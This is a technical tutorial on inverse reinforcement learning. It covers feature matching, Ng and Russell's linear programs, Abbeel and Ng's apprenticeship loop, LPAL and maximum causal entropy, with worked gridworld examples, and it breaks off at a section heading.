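# Inverse reinforcement learning with a known model and with a simulator: how the loop runs in each case and when a simulator is needed

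## The inverse problem, its loop, and five kinds of access to an environment

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave two reasons for solving the inverse problem: to acquire a skill from someone who already has it, and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

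The first reason matters because rewards are often hard to write down. Driving, for example, is far easier to demonstrate than to specify as a reward. A driver trades off speed, following distance, lane choice and pedestrian safety. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently state the weights of that trade-off.

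Most IRL methods guess a reward, work out what behaviour it would produce, and correct the guess where that behaviour differs from the expert's. This requires information about how the environment responds to actions, which may come from a complete table of probabilities, a program that can be run, a physical robot, or only the recordings of the expert.

### The decision problem and its inverse

The formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state $s'$, a distribution $\rho$ over start states, and a reward $r(s,a)$. It also has a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, a horizon $T$ after which the episode ends, or both. "Markov" means the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action.

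A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and the probability of a particular trajectory is a product:

$$p(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

The learner chooses the $\pi$ factors, and the environment fixes the $\rho$ and $P$ factors.

The value function of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average from a given state:

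$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The Q-function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon because it sets the time scale over which future rewards matter. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100 steps. In a finite MDP, at least one policy has the highest value from every state, and any such policy is optimal.

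The inverse problem starts with a Markov decision process (MDP) without its reward, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R. The learner has the MDP\R in some form, along with expert trajectories, and looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal or close to it.

Such a reward always exists, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, including the expert's. Any other constant reward does the same in a discounted problem. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that earlier work often used constant rewards to show that the inverse problem is ill-posed. Different nontrivial rewards can also produce the same optimal policy. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) distinguish differences between rewards that never change the optimal policy from differences that do.

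Multiplying the reward by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal. Neither does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward of each transition for some function $\Phi$ of the state. Along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on the policy. Differences in states the expert never entered matter more, because two rewards can be identical on everything in the demonstrations and still make opposite actions optimal elsewhere.

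Methods therefore need a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards. Some choose the reward that separates the expert from other policies by the widest margin, and others select the most random behaviour consistent with the data (maximum causal entropy is the version suited to random environments). *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes another option from recent work, estimating the whole set of rewards that fit and postponing the choice.

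### Three steps, repeated

Whatever the rule, the typical method runs a loop:

1. Find a policy that does well under the current reward.
2. Measure how that policy behaves.
3. Compare the measurement with the expert's behaviour, and update the reward.

The search inside step 1 is the inner loop, and the repetition of all three steps is the outer loop. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give a two-step schema, a reward update followed by a policy update, and include the measuring in the details of each algorithm. Treating the measuring as a separate step is useful here because steps 1 and 2 depend on the environment in different ways and step 3 does not depend on it.

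Step 2 needs a definition of "how a policy behaves" that permits comparison. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi$ might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. Substituting this into the value and moving the constant weights outside the expectation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho}[V^\pi(s_0)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\, w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big] = w\cdot\mu(\pi), \qquad \mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

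The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average over a run. The value of a policy depends on the policy only through this vector.

It follows that the learner can match the expert's performance without knowing the expert's reward. If the feature expectations of the learner's policy lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's vector $\mu_E$, then for every weight vector of length at most 1

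$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu_E| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\|_2 \le \epsilon,$$

and the expert's true weights, whatever they are, fall under this bound. Abbeel and Ng are explicit that their guarantee rests on matching feature expectations and that their algorithm need not recover the true reward. The guarantee does assume that the features are the right ones. If the true reward departs from the weighted sum, the learner's shortfall grows in proportion to the largest departure.

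The occupancy measure is a finer description of behaviour. It records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1. Weighting each pair's features by its occupancy gives the feature expectations, $\mu(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$. Replacing $\phi$ with $r$ in the same formula gives the policy's value under any reward $r$, including one represented by a neural network instead of a weighted sum of features.

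### Where the transition probabilities enter

Step 3 is the easy case. The expert's side of the comparison comes from data: with $m$ recorded trajectories, Abbeel and Ng estimate

$$\hat\mu_E = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_t\gamma^t\phi\big(s_t^{(i)},a_t^{(i)}\big),$$

cutting each trajectory off once discounting has made the rest negligible. (They define their features on states alone, but the algorithm works unchanged with actions included.) They then choose the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin. In the first round there is only one policy to beat, and the answer is simply the direction $\hat\mu_E - \mu(\pi_0)$: features that the expert accumulates more of gain weight, and features that the expert avoids lose it. When the best margin falls to $\epsilon$ or below, the loop stops. None of this arithmetic involves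 $P$.

The learner's side is another matter, since nobody has recorded the learner's policy in action. With the transition probabilities in hand, the state occupancies $d^\pi(s)$ solve a system of linear equations, one for each state:

$$d^\pi(s') = (1-\gamma)\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\pi(a|s)\,d^\pi(s).$$

Multiplying $d^\pi(s)$ by $\pi(a|s)$ then gives the occupancy of each pair. Without the transition probabilities, the learner can run the policy many times and average the discounted features over these rollouts, as it does for the expert. Abbeel and Ng allow either method, writing "compute (or estimate)" for this step. The estimate has sampling error, but the learner only needs to be able to run the environment from its usual start.

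Step 1 uses the transition probabilities most heavily. The classical methods for it are forms of dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Value iteration starts from arbitrary values $V_0$ and repeats

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

for all states. Policy iteration alternates between two operations. It first evaluates the current policy by solving

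$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

and then improves the policy by switching, in every state, to the action with the highest $Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V^\pi(s')$. Both methods converge to an optimal policy. As Chen and colleagues show, the error in the Q-function shrinks by at least a factor $\gamma$ per iteration, however many states there are. At $\gamma = 0.99$, just under 700 iterations are enough to divide the error by a thousand. The size of the problem shows up in the cost of each iteration, which has to pass over every state and action, and an IRL method pays that cost again for every reward it tries.

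In each of these formulas $P$ appears inside a sum over next states, and that sum is an average. A sample can stand in for an average. Q-learning, the best-known model-free method, keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in $s'$, it makes the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. No probability appears, only the one next state that happened to occur.

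Leaving reward and discount aside, suppose an action leads with probability 0.775 to a state worth 10, and otherwise to one of three states worth 2 each. Value iteration computes the average, 8.2, in a single calculation. Q-learning moves its estimate a little towards 10 after some trials and a little towards 2 after others, and settles near 8.2 only after many trials. It converges to the optimal Q-function if the step size shrinks suitably and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The usual way to ensure the second condition, described by Gammelli and colleagues, is to act at random a small fraction of the time.

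Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy directly, avoid the probabilities by a different route. The logarithm of the trajectory probability is a sum,

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \log\rho(s_0)+\sum_t\log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)+\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t),$$

and only the last part changes with $\theta$. Differentiating removes the start distribution and the transition probabilities. The learner can then estimate the gradient of its expected reward by averaging, over sampled trajectories, the total reward multiplied by $\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)$.

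The term "model-free" is slightly misleading here. Q-learning and policy gradients don't need to know the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, but they still need a program or the real world to generate next states with those probabilities. In IRL, this source of next states need not supply rewards, because the learner can score each transition with its current guess at the reward.

### Five kinds of access

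*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) orders the ways of collecting data from an MDP by which ones can simulate which others. A similar ordering for IRL, which adds the transition table at the top and demonstrations alone at the bottom, has five kinds of access. The demonstrations are available at every level.

The strongest kind of access is the transition table, from which the learner can read every $P(s'|s,a)$. Abbeel and Ng's first experiment has this kind of access to a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions, one for each compass direction. With 30% probability, an action fails and produces a random move. If that move is uniform over the four directions, the row for "north" in an interior cell contains 0.775 for the cell above and 0.075 for each of the other three neighbours. The table has 65,536 rows, one for each cell and action, and about a billion entries in full. Nearly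 all of them are zero, so a computer can store the table compactly and run value iteration on it exactly, as Abbeel and Ng did for each candidate reward.

With query access, the learner can name any state and action and receive a sampled next state, but not the probabilities behind it. Theory papers call this a generative model. In a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, for example, the state is four numbers (the position and speed of the cart, the angle of the pole and its rate of change). A programmer can set them to any values, apply a push to the left or right, and read off the next state. A learner with a transition table can always produce such samples. Conversely, a learner with query access can estimate the table by querying every state-action pair $N$ times and using the observed frequencies, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$. For the grid above, $N = 100$ takes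 6.5 million queries. The cart's states form a continuum, so there is no finite list of pairs to query.

Reset access lets the learner restart the environment from certain states and act from there. For example, a player using a video game emulator can reload a saved moment and try something else, but can't compose an arbitrary game situation from scratch. Li distinguishes two forms of reset access. A local simulator can return to any state the learner has already encountered, while the other form draws restart states from a supplied distribution. The states an expert visited are an obvious candidate for that distribution.

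Li's second form of reset access ranks below query access in what it lets a learner sample, but not always in how quickly it lets the learner learn. In a vast state space, being able to query any state is of limited use if the learner does not know which states are worth querying, and a good restart distribution provides that information. Li proves that in some problems where such a distribution exists, a learner that has only query access and searches within a fixed class of policies needs a number of samples exponential in the horizon.

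The physical world usually offers episodic access. A robot learning to carry a tray starts each attempt from its usual starting position. If it stumbles at the twentieth step, it cannot go back to the nineteenth and try the other foot, but has to start over and reach that point again. Gammelli and colleagues point out that trial and error on a real machine can also be expensive, or dangerous to people nearby. All three steps of the loop are still possible with episodic access. Feature expectations are averages over runs from the start distribution, so ordinary rollouts are enough to estimate them in step 2. Stronger access mainly makes the policy search in step 1 easier.

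The weakest kind of access is demonstrations alone. Gleave and Toyer mention car manufacturers that learn from their customers' driving. A manufacturer that has the driving logs but no test car or simulator faces an offline problem. Lazzati and colleagues note that most earlier formulations and algorithms assumed that the learner could interact with the environment and query the expert at will. The manufacturer can still compute $\hat\mu_E$ from its logs. It can also estimate transition probabilities, but only for the actions that its customers took in the situations they met. If no customer braked late on a wet road, the logs contain no information about the stopping distance in that case, and the manufacturer cannot work out how a candidate policy that brakes late would behave without making assumptions about the road that go beyond the data.

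## Small known MDPs: solving every candidate reward exactly

A learner that has the transition table of a small MDP can test any reward by calculation alone. Ng and Russell begin with this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterise all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal, then choose one.

### Which rewards fit a given policy

Suppose the reward depends only on the state, so that a vector $R$ with one entry per state describes it completely, and suppose the learner knows the expert's action in every state. Action labels are arbitrary, so the learner can relabel them state by state until the expert always takes action $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row $i$ holds the next-state probabilities after action $a$ in state $i$. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

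$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \ge 0,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the inequality holds in every component.

The product of the last two factors is the expert's value function $V$, which satisfies $V = R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, so $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The inverse exists because $\gamma<1$, and it expands into $I+\gamma P_{a_1}+\gamma^2P_{a_1}^2+\dots$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is therefore the expected discounted number of visits to state $j$ by an expert who starts in state $i$. Multiplying the inverse by $R$ weights each state's reward by these visits and sums the results, which gives the value of each starting state.

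Row $i$ of the first factor, $P_{a_1}-P_a$, is the difference in next-state probabilities between the expert's action $a_1$ and an alternative $a$. The whole product is therefore the value of the next state after the expert's action minus its value after $a$, assuming the agent follows the expert's policy from then on. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition this way from the requirement $P_{a_1}V\ge P_aV$. The reward of the present state drops out because it is the same whichever action the agent takes.

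For example, an agent in a world of two rooms, A and B, can stay in its current room or switch to the other. If the expert switches out of A and stays in B, the condition reduces to $R_B\ge R_A$, and half of all possible reward vectors fit. If the expert stays in both rooms, the condition requires both $R_A\ge R_B$ and $R_B\ge R_A$, so only constant rewards fit. Komanduru and Honorio, in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a class of problems in which no non-zero reward fits, but this claim overlooks the constant rewards.

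Checking the condition requires the whole transition table. There is one inequality for each state and each action the expert does not take there, so the 128-by-128 grid with four actions gives 49,152 inequalities in 16,384 unknown rewards. Each inequality uses the table's row for the untaken action, which no recording of the expert contains. The inverse also uses the rows for $a_1$ in every state the expert could reach, so changing a transition probability in a distant state can change the inequality for this one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025), which also addresses finite problems, likewise includes the transition matrix of every action in its problem definition.

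To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell solve

$$\max_R\ \sum_i\min_{a\ne a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big]_i-\lambda\|R\|_1$$

subject to the inequalities above and a cap $|R_i|\le R_{\max}$. The sum rewards a large gap between the expert's action and the next best one in each state. The penalty $\lambda\|R\|_1$, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards, favours rewards that are zero in most states. The cap is necessary because without it one could widen the gaps for ever by scaling $R$ up. After a few auxiliary variables replace the minimum and the absolute values, this is a linear program, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints, for which fast standard solvers exist.

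The user chooses $\lambda$, and the solution depends on it. For the expert who goes to room B, the objective is $2(R_B-R_A)-\lambda(|R_A|+|R_B|)$. The solution puts $R_{\max}$ in B and $-R_{\max}$ in A when $\lambda$ is below 2, but it is zero everywhere when $\lambda$ is above 2. The program was meant to exclude this all-zero reward because it is useless.

Errors in the table are another difficulty. Komanduru and Honorio generated random MDPs with five states and five actions, and others with seven of each, and estimated the transition probabilities from samples. They computed a reward from the estimates and then checked whether the expert's policy was optimal for that reward under the true probabilities. Ng and Russell's program did much worse than a variant that minimises $\|R\|_1$ while requiring every inequality to hold by a margin of 1, probably because the original program permits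 ties, and a small error in a probability can turn a tie into a violation. The experiment used $\gamma=0.1$, an effective horizon of barely more than one step, so it provides little evidence about long tasks.

Ng and Russell also give an algorithm for cases where the learner knows the expert's policy only from recorded trajectories. It makes the reward a weighted sum of features and keeps a growing list of candidate policies. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes it, the learner estimates the value of the expert and of every candidate by averaging over trajectories, uses linear programming to choose the weights that best separate the expert from the candidates, finds an optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the list. The recordings replace only the description of the expert, so the learner must still solve a full decision problem for each new reward and either run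 each candidate policy in the environment or compute its value from the table. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, calls the algorithm impractical but an important first step.

### Abbeel and Ng's loop

Four years later Abbeel and Ng turned this scheme into an algorithm with a guarantee. Its max-margin form runs as follows:

1. Take any policy $\pi_0$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu(\pi_0)$.
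2. Find the weights $w$, with $\|w\|_2\le1$, and the largest margin $t$ for which $w\cdot\mu_E\ge w\cdot\mu(\pi_j)+t$ holds for every policy $\pi_j$ found so far.
3. If $t\le\epsilon$, stop.
4. Solve the MDP for the reward $w\cdot\phi$ and add the optimal policy to the list.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is a quadratic program because the constraint on the length of $w$ involves squares. A support vector machine (a standard classification method) solves the same problem when it separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap. Here one set contains only $\mu_E$, and the other contains the feature expectations of the earlier policies.

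Parr explains the loop as constraint generation. Ideally, the expert would do at least as well as every policy under $w$, but a problem with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions has $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies, far too many to list. Step 4 finds the policy that does best under the current weights. This policy's constraint is the one the weights violate most, and the next round of step 2 has to take it into account.

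With a transition table, step 5 is exact. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities under the policy, with entries $\sum_a\pi(a|s)P(s'|s,a)$, and let $\phi_i$ be the vector that lists feature $i$ in every state. Treating feature $i$ as if it were the reward gives a linear system for its discounted total from each starting state:

$$(I-\gamma P_\pi)\,v_i=\phi_i,\qquad \mu_i(\pi)=\sum_s\rho(s)\,v_i(s).$$

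Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, count $k$ such systems for $k$ features. Solving once for the state occupancies and using them to weight all the features gives the same numbers. In the two rooms with $\gamma=0.9$ and a start in A, an agent that always stays makes a discounted total of 10 visits to A and none to B. An agent that switches at once and then stays in B makes 1 visit to A and a discounted total of 9 to B.

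When the loop stops, at least one policy on the list comes within $\epsilon$ of the expert for any given weight vector. Which policy does so may depend on the weights, and the learner does not know the true ones. Abbeel and Ng suggest either having the designer look through the policies and pick one that behaves acceptably, or computing the mixture of policies whose average feature expectations are closest to $\mu_E$. To follow the mixture, an agent draws one policy at random at the start of a run and keeps it until the end. The mixture needs at most $k+1$ policies.

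The projection form of the algorithm dispenses with the quadratic program and builds the mixture as it goes. It keeps a single point $\bar\mu$, which starts at $\mu(\pi_0)$, and uses $w=\mu_E-\bar\mu$ as the next reward weights. After solving the MDP and obtaining the new policy's $\mu(\pi)$, it moves $\bar\mu$ along the straight line towards $\mu(\pi)$, to the place nearest $\mu_E$:

$$\bar\mu\leftarrow\bar\mu+\alpha\,(\mu(\pi)-\bar\mu),\qquad \alpha=\frac{(\mu(\pi)-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{\|\mu(\pi)-\bar\mu\|_2^2}.$$

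Suppose the expert in the two rooms stays in A throughout half of its runs and goes to B in the other half, so that $\mu_E=(5.5,\,4.5)$. Starting from the policy that always stays, $\bar\mu=(10,0)$ and $w=(-4.5,\,4.5)$. The best policy for those weights goes straight to B and has feature expectations $(1,9)$, so it spends more time in B than the expert does. The formula gives $\alpha=0.5$, which makes the new $\bar\mu$ equal to $\mu_E$. An equal mixture of the two policies therefore matches the expert after the MDP has been solved only once, although neither policy does so alone. The weights that produced the match explain the expert's behavior poorly, because the expert is indifferent between the rooms but the weights make staying in A a mistake.

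A mixture is awkward to deploy, but with the transition table we can replace it with a single ordinary policy. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) prove in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* that we can average the component policies' visit frequencies and, in each state, choose actions in proportion to their averaged frequencies. The resulting policy has the same value as the mixture. In the example, the averaged frequencies in room A are 5 for staying and 0.5 for switching, so the ordinary policy leaves A with probability 1/11 at each step. Its expected totals are again 5.5 and 4.5.

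### The number of rounds and the cost of each

Abbeel and Ng prove that both forms stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\right)$$

iterations. The proof rests on the fact that the policy from step 4 does at least as well as the expert under the current weights. Its feature expectations therefore lie at least as far in the direction of $\mu_E$ as $\mu_E$ itself does, and moving towards them brings $\bar\mu$ closer. As long as the distance exceeds $\epsilon$, each round shrinks it at least by the factor $\sqrt{k/(k+(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)}$. With every feature between 0 and 1, the distance cannot start above $\sqrt k/(1-\gamma)$, and the bound follows.

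This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, so with 64 features it is the same for a grid of a thousand cells as for a grid of a million. Abbeel and Ng's bound on demonstrations doesn't depend on the number of states either. It guarantees success with probability $1-\delta$ given $\frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$ trajectories. Both are worst-case bounds, and the first is very loose. With 64 features and a target of $(1-\gamma)\epsilon=0.01$, it allows about 8.6 million rounds, while Abbeel and Ng plotted about 30 in their own test.

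The computation in each round grows with the number of states. Syed, Bowling and Schapire put the worst case for one sweep of value iteration at $|S|^2|A|$ operations, since any state might lead to any other. That is about a billion operations for the 128 by 128 grid. A program that skips the zeros in the transition table needs only a few hundred thousand per sweep, and this number grows in proportion to the number of states instead of its square.

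Later work reduced the number of rounds, but each round still requires finding an optimal policy for a new reward. Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which one player picks the reward weights that make the learner do worst relative to the expert, and the other picks policies. Their multiplicative-weights algorithm shifts weight towards the features on which the current policy lags behind the expert, and the number of iterations grows with $\log k$ instead of $k\log k$. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, found that the projection form is an instance of the Frank-Wolfe optimisation method from 1956. Known results for that method remove the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound. Adding steps that take weight away from unhelpful earlier policies makes the number of rounds grow only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The constant in this bound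 depends on the geometry of the achievable feature expectations, and Zahavy and colleagues could not express it in terms of the MDP.

### A gridworld and a driving simulator

Abbeel and Ng's gridworld is a clean test of the loop because value iteration solves it exactly for every candidate reward. The grid has 128 by 128 cells, and 30% of moves fail. They divided it into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells and used one feature per region, equal to 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere. About one region in ten carried a positive reward, hidden from the learner, and the expert followed an optimal policy. When the learner knew the expert's feature expectations exactly, the two forms of the algorithm converged at similar speeds, though the projection form was slightly faster.

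Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations. They compared the loop with a learner that copied the expert's action in any cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, and with two others that applied a single rule throughout each region, based on how the expert had acted there. The loop approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories. The copier needed far more, and the learners with regional rules never reached it, since the best move can differ between cells of the same region. However, the loop had the advantage of using the transition table, which the other learners did not use. Abbeel and Ng say they were interested in how many demonstrations a learner needs, and that they did not use the demonstrations to learn the transition probabilities.

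The second test was a simulated three-lane highway. The learner's car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than the traffic, and could steer into any lane or onto either verge. Fifteen features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in it. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which ranged from avoiding all collisions to hitting as many cars as possible. For each style the algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and Abbeel and Ng then chose a policy by inspection.

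The learned policies qualitatively reproduced every driving style. The careful driver never collided, and the policy learned from that demonstration spent 0.01% of its time in collision. The learned reward weight for collisions was negative for the careful driver and strongly positive for the aggressive one. Other behavior matched less closely. The aggressive driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, but the learned policy spent only 32% there. Nobody had specified a true reward for any style, so the policies couldn't be scored to see whether such differences mattered.

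This experiment already uses both a simulator and a planner. The human drove in the simulator, and rollouts measured how often a learned policy collided or changed lanes. The planner searched for a good policy on a discretised version of the problem, which replaces the cars' continuous positions with a finite set of states. This is possible when the simulator's rules are simple enough to convert into a table. Discretising also adds an error that the gridworld did not have, because an optimal policy for the coarse model may be suboptimal on the simulated road.

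### Removing the loop

Abbeel and Ng closed their paper with the suggestion that a linear program over visit frequencies might replace their algorithm, at least for small problems. Syed, Bowling and Schapire worked this out as Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning (LPAL). Its unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, which form an occupancy measure without the factor $1-\gamma$. A set of non-negative numbers is the visit record of some policy exactly when

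$$\sum_a x(s',a)=\rho(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,x(s,a)\qquad\text{for every state } s'.$$

The left side counts visits to $s'$, and the right side counts arrivals there, from the start distribution or from other states. If the reward were known, maximising $\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ under these constraints would solve the MDP. For an unknown reward, LPAL maximises a number $B$ subject to the same constraints and

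$$B\le\sum_{s,a}\phi_i(s,a)\,x(s,a)-\hat\mu_{E,i}\qquad\text{for every feature } i.$$

The solution is the policy that maximizes its smallest lead over the expert across all features. This protects the learner if the true weights are non-negative and sum to 1, which is a stronger assumption than Abbeel and Ng's. The learner's total lead is then a weighted average of its leads on the features, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them. A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can include it twice, once with its sign reversed.

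One call to a solver replaces all the rounds, and the policy follows from the solution as $\pi(a|s)=x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$. By linear programming duality, the multipliers on the feature constraints are non-negative weights that sum to 1. These weights define a reward, even though the reward is not a variable in the program. It is the reward least favourable to the learner, which may differ from the one the expert had in mind.

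The program needs a variable for every state-action pair because the policy is unknown. With one variable per state, the constraints would contain products of visit frequencies and action probabilities, $d(s)\,\pi(a|s)$, and would no longer be linear. Treating each product as a single unknown keeps the constraints linear but adds variables. The 128 by 128 grid has 65,536 variables and 16,384 visit-counting constraints, whose coefficients come from the transition table.

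Syed, Bowling and Schapire timed how long each method took to find a policy worth at least 95% of the expert's on grids with 64 regions and up to 256 by 256 cells. At 128 by 128, LPAL took 80 seconds, while the multiplicative-weights loop with policy iteration inside it took 308. At 256 by 256, LPAL took 589 seconds and the loop took 1,470. LPAL's advantage was much greater with many features. On a 48 by 48 grid with a separate feature for every cell, it took 11 seconds and the loop took 1,402.

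LPAL did worse than the loop when the expert's behavior revealed little about the true reward. In a driving simulator, Syed, Bowling and Schapire used experts who each excelled at one thing, such as speed, and then scored the learned policies under randomly drawn reward weights. The expert who avoided collisions averaged 6.32, compared with 7.26 for LPAL's policy and 8.76 for the loop's. Several policies can beat the expert by the same worst-case margin, and LPAL has no good rule for choosing among them.

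Recent papers such as *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) build on the same visit-counting constraints. Both define their MDPs with finite sets of states and actions, so the number of constraints is finite.

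## Soft value iteration and a worked example

Abbeel and Ng's loop finds behaviour that matches the expert's feature expectations, but usually many behaviours do, and the loop gives no reason to prefer one. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose the matching behaviour with the highest entropy, a standard measure of randomness. Any less random behaviour would favour some actions over others without support from the demonstrations.

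The 2008 method measures the entropy of whole trajectories, which suits environments where every action has a certain outcome. Two years later Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, adapted the idea to random environments by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. This quantity is the causal entropy:

$$H(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\Big].$$

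An even choice between two actions contributes $\log 2\approx0.693$ (before discounting), and a certain choice contributes nothing. The subscript on $\pi_t$ lets the policy change as the end of the episode approaches. Maximum causal entropy IRL solves

$$\max_\pi\ H(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu(\pi)=\mu_E.$$

The 2010 paper also justifies the principle as a way of making cautious predictions. Suppose a forecaster predicts the expert's actions one at a time and receives a penalty of $-\log p$ for each action, where $p$ is the probability the forecast gave it. The forecaster knows only the transition probabilities and the expert's feature expectations. Forecasting with the maximum causal entropy policy gives the smallest expected penalty in the worst case.

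### From the constraint to a reward

No reward appears in this problem. One emerges from the method of Lagrange multipliers, which replaces each constraint with a price for violating it. Let the vector $\theta$ hold one price per feature. (In the policy-gradient formula $\theta$ stood for the parameters of a policy; from here on it stands for those of a reward.) The Lagrangian is

$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta)=H(\pi)+\theta\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\theta\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi_t(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]-\theta\cdot\mu_E.$$

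For a fixed $\theta$, the last term is constant, so the best policy maximizes the total of $\theta\cdot\phi$ plus a bonus of $-\log\pi$ for acting unpredictably. The entries of $\theta$ therefore act as reward weights. We call this policy $\pi_\theta$ and the maximum it attains $g(\theta)$.

Each $g(\theta)$ is an upper limit on the entropy of any matching policy, because for such a policy $\mu(\pi)-\mu_E$ is zero and $\Lambda$ is just its entropy. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper limits by minimising $g$ over $\theta$. Being a maximum of functions that are linear in $\theta$, $g$ is convex, so a downhill search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Its slope is

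$$\nabla g(\theta)=\mu(\pi_\theta)-\mu_E.$$

Changing $\theta$ slightly also changes the best policy, but that has no first-order effect on $\Lambda$, because the policy is already at the maximum. A downhill step is then

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big(\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta)\big),$$

which raises the weight of any feature that the expert accumulates more of than the learner does. Where the slope is zero, $\pi_\theta$ matches the expert and its entropy equals the upper limit $g(\theta)$, so no other matching policy is more random.

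Gleave and Toyer derive the same update from maximum likelihood. If the expert acts according to $\pi_\theta$ for some unknown $\theta$, then $\mu_E-\mu(\pi_\theta)$ is the gradient of the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, with later actions discounted. Maximum likelihood and maximum entropy therefore lead to the same weights, provided there are enough demonstrations for their transition frequencies to match $P$.

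### The backward pass

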